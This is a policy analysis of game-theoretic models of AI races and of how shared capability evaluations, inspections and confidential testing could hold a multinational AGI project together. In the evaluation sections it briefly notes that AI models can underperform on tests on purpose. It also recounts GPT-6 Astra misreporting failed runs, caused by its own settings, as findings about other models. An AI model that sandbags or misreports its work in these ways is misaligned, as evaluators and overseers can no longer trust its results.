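With a four-year delay, keeping an agreement to stop is better than waiting for proof, because waiting would bring years of needless danger if the rival had stopped. The agreement can therefore hold, although both firms might instead race until disaster.

With a one-year delay, each firm is better off waiting for the other to stop. If both wait, neither has a reason to stop first, because stopping first is worth less than never stopping. Both therefore race until a disaster happens.

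With a six-month detection delay, stopping first becomes slightly better than never stopping, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon notice and follow. Faster detection therefore first ends restraint and then begins to restore it. For a firm this distrustful, an agreement to stop fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 7 months.

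The recovery is gradual. Fudenberg and Koh's result still allows two willing firms to race forever up to 90% of the time with a six-month delay, and up to 38% with a one-month delay. The harmful stretch also occurs only in a narrow range of distrust. With these figures, a firm must think there is between about a 7% and 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A more trusting firm can stop first, before faster detection destroys the agreement.

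Members of a joint project could face a similar problem if they agreed to close their national programmes. Each might keep its own running until it had proof that the others had closed theirs. Inspections that reported after a year could encourage this, while monthly ones would make it safer to close first. But members who work together every day should trust one another more than the firms in this example do, so the harmful stretch may not matter much to them. Governments, unlike the firms, could also restart a programme. Fudenberg and Koh think the threat of restarting could support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

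### Finding out that a partner has sped up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a second model by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms speed up and slow down freely. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms can advance their AI's capability. They can keep capability in step with safety research and run no risk, or race ahead and risk a disaster. Each firm sees the other's internal progress only after a fixed lag, when the other deploys its model.

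A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the larger the lead and the more profitable it is to break away. Whether firms keep restraining themselves depends on both this lag and the danger. In the illustration below, a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 35% and cuts its rival's by 22%. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed.

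| Yearly rate of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which firms can sustain restraint |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 3% | About 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 8.9 years |
| 20% | Any lag |

A 2% danger is too small to make restraint worthwhile, even if each firm can see the other's work almost at once. At 20%, a firm would hold back even if it could not see its rival's work for decades. Learning about internal models sooner makes a difference only between these extremes. Even there, it makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the lag is. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms cared about harm to society.

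Of these models, this one applies best to a joint project. A member that secretly builds up a national programme gains a lead that lasts until its partners notice and respond. If they would notice within weeks, it gains little. Partners therefore benefit from knowing what each member is doing, even if they can't rank one another's strength. A project could report new training runs quickly without publishing each member's solo chance, though the size of a run would give some hint of it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help partners notice sooner.

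In the model, the threat of a race deters a secret programme. Partners in a joint project could threaten a milder response, such as cutting off the member's chips. This threat is more credible because carrying it out would hurt the partners less, but it may not remove the lead the member has already built.

### Doubt about who would win

Before AGI exists, members may also doubt whether anyone knows how to build it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions.

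In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the two are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. When uncertainty is low, a state will join its rival's pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. When uncertainty is moderate, that threshold falls to 0.76 times. The threshold is higher for a state that expects its rival to keep racing, but it also falls, from 8.9 to 2.2 times.

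However, in the equations one of the two states always wins. Uncertainty makes it harder to predict which, but the model doesn't allow for both to fail. The uncertainty is therefore equivalent to lower decisiveness, with *m* falling from 10 to 5 between the two cases. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that less decisive races are usually safer, but it adds little independent support because both models use the same kind of formula for the chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues also expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause more stable, but they have not modelled it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this would depend on how decisive the race was.

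News about how to build AGI could therefore matter as much to a joint project as news about who is strongest. Suppose the members learn that a particular method will almost certainly work if someone runs it on enough chips. Nobody's relative strength has changed, but the member with the most chips now has a much better chance of winning alone, and it may leave if its share is fixed.

### An experiment on falling behind

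The models assume that states work out their best strategy and follow it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) examined what people do when they can see exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more units of experimental money that round, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two players split them if they tied.

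Unsafe choices also carried a risk of a setback that wiped out all the player's earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. It applied only to players who won or tied.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players whose maximum risk was 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those whose maximum was 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

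The finding in the title came from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which raised the odds by about 83% for a player who was level in the race and had just played safe. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose unsafe development again.

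The rules, rather than fear of losing, may explain part of the effect. The setback applied only to players who won or tied, so a player who was sure to lose could choose unsafe development at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 units each round. But a state that fell behind in a real race would still suffer from a disaster that its own AI caused.

The experiment did not test disclosure, because every player could see the opponent's progress, choices and accumulated risk. Still, it gives some reason to doubt one benefit that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect from public information. In their model, a state that learns it is far behind stops cutting corners, but players in the experiment who could see they were behind did not generally become more careful. A player could gain at most half a step per round, though, so the gaps were small and few players can have thought the race was hopeless.

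The response to an opponent's last move may carry over better. Members who learn that a partner has started a secret training run might well start their own, even if they would rather keep the project going. Testing whether hidden capability makes this worse would require an experiment that conceals progress from some pairs of players and shows it to others. To study exit, the experiment would also have to start players with a shared prize and let them choose whether to give up their share and race.

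## Whether shared evaluations could correct beliefs

A shared evaluation is a test of AI models whose method and results the participating states can see and accept. Even an imperfect test could greatly help a joint project. In the earlier example, a member is equally likely to be strong, with a solo chance of 0.5, or weak, with a solo chance of 0.2. Its partners offer it 0.1. It leaves whenever it is strong, so the project breaks up half the time.

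Suppose the member also takes a test that a strong member passes 90% of the time and a weak one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the partners should put the probability that the member is strong at 82%, which is above the 60% at which the generous offer of 0.4 becomes worthwhile, so they make that offer. After a fail, they should put the probability at 11% and make the low offer. With the test, the project breaks up only when a strong member fails, which happens 5% of the time.

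For shared evaluations to correct their beliefs, the states must agree on tasks, submit models, run the tests under known conditions, report the results and revise their estimates of their chances of succeeding alone, and any of these steps could go wrong.

### Agreeing on tasks

Governments would probably argue first about which tasks to include, because the choice can decide who looks ahead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. If two members of a joint project owned these models, one would want more mathematics in the test and the other more software engineering.

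Benchmark scores may also miss real ability. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on these tasks.

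In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work. Three reasonable evaluations of the same two models therefore produced a rough tie, a clear lead for one and first place for the other. A government that chose its test after seeing the results could defend almost any view of who was ahead.

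The 17-point gap is also hard to interpret, because nobody can convert a difference in the share of requirements met into months of progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

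GDPx tests the ability to do AI research as one of 11 domains, but it has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain. If each task is graded pass or fail, a model that passes half of them has a standard error of 11 points on its score in one domain. A gap of 17 points between two models in that domain could easily be due to chance.

Existing benchmarks would save the states little work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Developers can also train their models on public questions. Private questions prevent this only if their writers keep them from their own country's developers. Each state could instead write a sealed batch of tasks, and the project could score each state's model only on the batches that other states wrote. To stop a state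 from writing impossible tasks for its rivals, the project could require that human experts solve each task first.

### Why a member might submit its best model

A state may withhold its best model and submit a weaker one, and models can underperform on tests, so a low score is poor evidence of weakness. A high score on new, well-guarded tasks is good evidence of strength. Shared evaluations are therefore more useful to a strong member trying to convince its partners of its strength than to partners looking for a secret programme.

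How the project uses the scores affects which models members submit. Members have a reason to submit their best models if higher scores bring a larger share, and to submit weaker ones if higher scores bring inspections or limits on chips. A project that uses one test for both purposes will probably get less candid submissions than one that uses separate tests.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under certain conditions, parties with favourable evidence will volunteer it, which forces the others to reveal theirs. In a simple example, a member's chance of succeeding alone is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Its partners give it a share equal to their average estimate of that chance. An even split of the gains produces this share when both sides would lose the same amount from a break-up.

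If no member proves anything, each gets 0.35. A member with a solo chance of 0.4 or 0.5 does better by proving it. The partners then know that a silent member has a chance of 0.2 or 0.3, so they offer 0.25, and a member with 0.3 does better by proving it too. Only a member with 0.2 stays silent, so the partners can infer its chance as well.

The argument requires that members cannot fake the evidence and lose nothing by showing it. Partners must know that a member has evidence and be suspicious if it shows none. The member must also gain from looking stronger. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes how disclosure can fail when these conditions do not hold.

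The need to keep methods secret can break the condition that proving its strength does a member little harm. If the proof would expose a training method and reduce a member's solo chance by 0.2, even the strongest member would get only 0.3 by proving its strength, compared with 0.35 by staying silent. All the members then stay silent, and none can infer from another's silence that it is weak. The strongest member leaves, because going alone is worth 0.4 to it (again assuming that each side loses 0.1 from a break-up).

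A strong member may also have nothing to show yet, perhaps because its best model is still training. If half of all members lacked proof, the partners would estimate the chance of any member that showed none at about 0.32. A member with a chance of 0.3 could then withhold its proof and be taken for one that had none. A member with a chance of 0.5 but no proof would be credited with only 0.32 and would leave.

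A member may gain nothing by proving its strength, even if the proof is free and perfect. Ali and colleagues point out that a buyer who proves how much she values a good gains nothing if the seller then charges her exactly that much. Similarly, in the model with one final offer, a member that proves its solo chance is 0.5 gets an offer of 0.4, exactly what leaving is worth to it. The project survives because of the proof, but the partners get the whole gain. To give strong members a reason to take part, the states could agree before the test how its result would change the shares.

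Partners may also be too trusting when a member withholds its results. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Partners who made this mistake would overestimate weak members and give them overly generous terms. That is unfair to the others, but it is less likely to drive a member out than giving a strong member too little.

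### When inspection reveals too much

Evaluation can also expose secrets unrelated to the question it was meant to answer. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is this trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot make a deal.

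Their condition for a state to keep its promise applies fairly directly to a member that has agreed not to run a secret AI programme. Leaving out discounting, it is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the partners detect it in that period if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest benefit the partners can offer for compliance and withdraw if they discover cheating, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, and *k* is the programme's cost.

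With *S* at 0.2, *G* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.02, a programme with a 10% chance of success per period requires inspections that detect it 22% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required detection rate rises to 63%. If inspections that detect more than half of all secret programmes would also expose the member's training methods, a deal is possible in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Faster AI progress could therefore make inspections fail even if the inspectors work as well as before.

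Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the states can inspect more. Their main example of the trade-off is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the Americans, which contributed to the 2003 war.

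Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. A weak member of an AGI project might likewise avoid a test because a poor result would reveal its weakness and could reduce its share.

Outsiders can find and count data centres, as they can warships. Training methods are much harder to inspect safely, because inspectors who read the code to answer one question could also learn the answers to many others. Members could reduce this exposure by testing what a model does without examining its code or weights.

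Even a model's answers could help partners improve their own models. The Shanghai researchers in the earlier distillation case improved a model using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. A shared evaluation with thousands of tasks would produce a similar number, so a member might agree to publish its score but refuse to let its partners keep the transcripts.

### Joint tests so far

Governments have already practised testing models together, though not to determine who is ahead. Several of them founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

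Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine founders in Forethought's plan are members, and two more, Germany and the Netherlands, are covered by the European Union. The ninth, New Zealand, is not a member, and neither is China.

The network has run three joint exercises:

| Date | What the participants tested | What they practised |
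|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect | Comparing methods and making the platforms work together |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Testing across many languages |
| July 2025 | AI agents, which plan and use tools, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Common methods for testing agents |

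The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the pilot focused on lessons about method rather than the model's scores. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led both later exercises (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The United States, whose models matter most, does not appear in the Australian account of the second exercise or in UK AISI's list for the third.

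Members of the network met in Seoul in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced their first joint guidance on testing. The guidance covers how to choose tasks, run automated tests and draw out a model's capabilities. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, test agents or design new evaluations, all of which a joint AGI project would need.

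Members of a joint project would disagree about whether to give every model the same instructions in a shared evaluation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to grade every model's answers the same way, but not always to give every model the same instructions. Instructions that suit one model can make another look weaker than it is. But if each state could prepare its own model for the test, the scores would partly measure its engineers' skill at this preparation.

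A single badly chosen setting can also make a result misleading. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Governments could make the same mistake. A model that would otherwise solve 80% of the tasks would score only 62% if 22% of its runs returned no answer, and its owner would have good reason to reject the result.

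Governments have also tested foreign models without the developer's help, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3. They could do this because Moonshot had released the model, so these tests do not show how to examine a model that its owner wants to keep secret.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a workshop's proposal to share evaluations to reduce mistrust between states. The workshop noted that states are reluctant to reveal national capabilities but can cooperate on safety research without sharing research into performance. Such cooperation helps with safety, but the dispute over a member's chance of building AGI alone is about performance.

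### Testing a model without seeing it

A state could let others test a secret model if it trusted the computer that ran the test. It would load the encrypted model onto secured chips, the other states would load encrypted tasks, and the machine would output only a signed score. The other states would not see the model's weights, and the model's owner would not see the tasks.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose adding a small processor to each AI chip to verify how the chip is used, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Companies already use security modules with some of these features. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial versions to fall short of what rival states would need, because manufacturers design them for lower stakes and rush to release new chips.

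States would also worry about hidden weaknesses in the design. Many people have suspected the American National Security Agency of secretly weakening two encryption standards. To guard against such weaknesses, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification, and that the device containing both lock itself if their outputs differ. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around the two.

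For ordinary production, Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one chip in a thousand closely. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. But stealing a model might take only one compromised chip, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time. A test centre needs far fewer chips than an AI industry, so the states could buy twice as many as they needed, examine a random half and use the rest. They would have a 50% chance of finding a single bad chip, assuming the examination always recognised one.

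Cryptography lets others check a result without trusting the owner's hardware. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that those weights gave a particular answer, which reveals nothing else about them. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM system proved one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 1,000 runs would take about ten days on one machine. More machines would shorten this, but frontier models are much larger, and an agent may take thousands of steps on one task.

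Both approaches can prevent a state from changing its model during a test or inventing a score, but they cannot show that the state submitted its best model or that nobody had told its developers the tasks beforehand.

### A full report, a coarse result or a mediator

The states also have to decide how much of the result to share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours as much openness as possible, except about details such as dangerous biological or cyber test material. But in a joint project, sharing less may sometimes keep the members together just as well.

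In this example, a member's solo chance is equally likely to be 0.15, 0.40 or 0.50. Each side would lose 0.1 from a break-up, and the partners make one final offer. The table assumes that the test measures the solo chance perfectly.

| What the partners learn | Offer if 0.15 | Offer if 0.40 | Offer if 0.50 | Who leaves | Partners' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.62 |
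| The exact result | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Nobody | 0.75 |
| Whether it is above 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Nobody | 0.72 |
| Whether it is above 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

A pass mark at 0.30 keeps every member in, as a full report does. The member with 0.40 prefers the pass mark and has more reason to take the test, because the partners cannot tell it from the strongest member and so offer it 0.40 instead of 0.30. But if the pass mark is 0.45, the partners cannot tell this member from the weakest one, and the member leaves.

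This agrees with the main result of Ali and colleagues, that many kinds of partial disclosure can be stable without enforcement when a party never gains by revealing everything. Their result also allows equilibria in which members reveal nothing, so a project cannot count on its members to disclose a useful amount voluntarily.

Among coarse results, a ranking of the members would be worse than a pass mark. The leader would learn that it was first, but not whether its lead was two weeks or two years. With fixed shares, knowing it was first could prompt it to leave, even if the lead were too small to matter.

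A mediator could see everything and pass on only a conclusion, such as the member's chance of succeeding alone or a recommended share. The partners could still infer from a recommended share of 0.40 that the mediator thinks the member is strong, but the mediator could keep the reason for that strength private.

A confidential test by a mediator could persuade the member in the earlier example to stay. That member left, with an expected payoff of 0.4, because proving its solo chance of 0.5 would have exposed its method and brought it a share of only 0.35. If the mediator confirms the 0.5 and keeps the method secret, an even split gives the member 0.5, so it stays. Taking the test is better for the member than leaving unless it thinks the chance of a leak is above two-thirds.

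That is a generous margin, but the mediator would hold several countries' secrets at once and would be an obvious target for spies. Coe and Vaynman note that inspection teams may include spies from the monitoring side. The states could choose staff from a country outside the project. Singapore, for example, has helped lead two of the network's exercises and is not a founder in Forethought's plan, though it has AI interests of its own.

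METR's assessment of Anthropic is a small precedent. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders had to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. A government would find it harder to trust a mediator this way if doing so meant giving up part of its share, so a full report may be more persuasive even when it is no more accurate.

### From a score to a solo chance

Even with a perfectly accurate evaluation score, estimating a state's chance of succeeding alone would be mostly guesswork. The score measures a model that exists today, while the chance also depends on how much compute the state will have and how fast its models will improve.

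Two states' models could tie on a shared evaluation even though one state is improving 20% faster. If the slower state is three years from AGI, the faster one is two and a half years away. If the forecast of that six-month gap has a standard deviation of 12 months, the faster state has a 69% chance of finishing first, but an official who looked only at the tied scores would say 50%.

Repeated tests could slowly reveal the difference in speed. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rises by about 14 points a year, and the margin of error for one model was about 2 points either way. If one state improved at that rate and the other improved 20% faster, the gap between them would change by 2.8 points a year. With two tests of each state, the margin of error on the measured change would be about 4 points, so the tests would have to be almost a year and a half apart to detect it. AGI might arrive,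 or a member might leave, before then.

Scores for the same model can also vary. Lee put Fable 5.1 at 164, while Epoch AI's October newsletter listed it at 166. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress, enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

Officials can also interpret the same result very differently. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a paying client, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. One minister could report that the first model was two and a half times as good, and another that both failed on most projects. If the states also reported a range for the chance of succeeding alone, they would at least be arguing about the quantity that matters. They would also need to report each member's compute, which no test of a model measures.

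### Whether officials would change their minds

A test changes the project's outcome only if officials revise their beliefs enough. In the example at the start of this section, a pass should raise the partners' estimate that the member is strong from 50% to 82%. Partners who raise their estimate by only a quarter of that amount reach 58%. They then make the same low offer as before, and a strong member leaves even though it passed the test.

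Iraq is a discouraging precedent. Coe and Vaynman describe how American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, mostly because they presumed it was. Iraq had successfully hidden its programmes in the past, so the agencies did not take the lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes had ended. Iraq's record and its obstruction of inspectors gave them some reason to think this way. Partners who suspect a member of hiding its best model could likewise refuse to take a low score as a sign that the member has nothing better.

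In the Eurofighter talks, the simulator at Warton settled the engine dispute for the Germans and Italians, but the French would not use it. Putting the simulator somewhere other than a competitor's factory would have removed one of their reasons for refusing, but probably not the more important one, which was that they had their own fighter to protect.

A government that has paid for a national AI programme has a side to defend, like the participants in the mock lawsuits. It would therefore probably benefit more from listing the programme's weaknesses before it sees the results than from a warning about bias.

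The experiment by Jin and colleagues gives some reason to test often, since repeated feedback seems to make people more sceptical when others withhold information. Its participants were not officials, and each round was simpler than a dispute about AGI. Still, a project that tested models every three months would give governments many chances to find out that they were wrong, which a decision to leave cannot do.

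Each government could use those chances by predicting how every member's model, including its own, would do and lodging the written predictions with the mediator beforehand. It would have to agree to the tasks first, so that it could not blame them for a bad result. A minister who predicts in March that the national model will come second will still have excuses if it comes fifth in June. But by the fourth or fifth such result, his cabinet colleagues would have a record to weigh against his estimate of the country's chance of winning alone.
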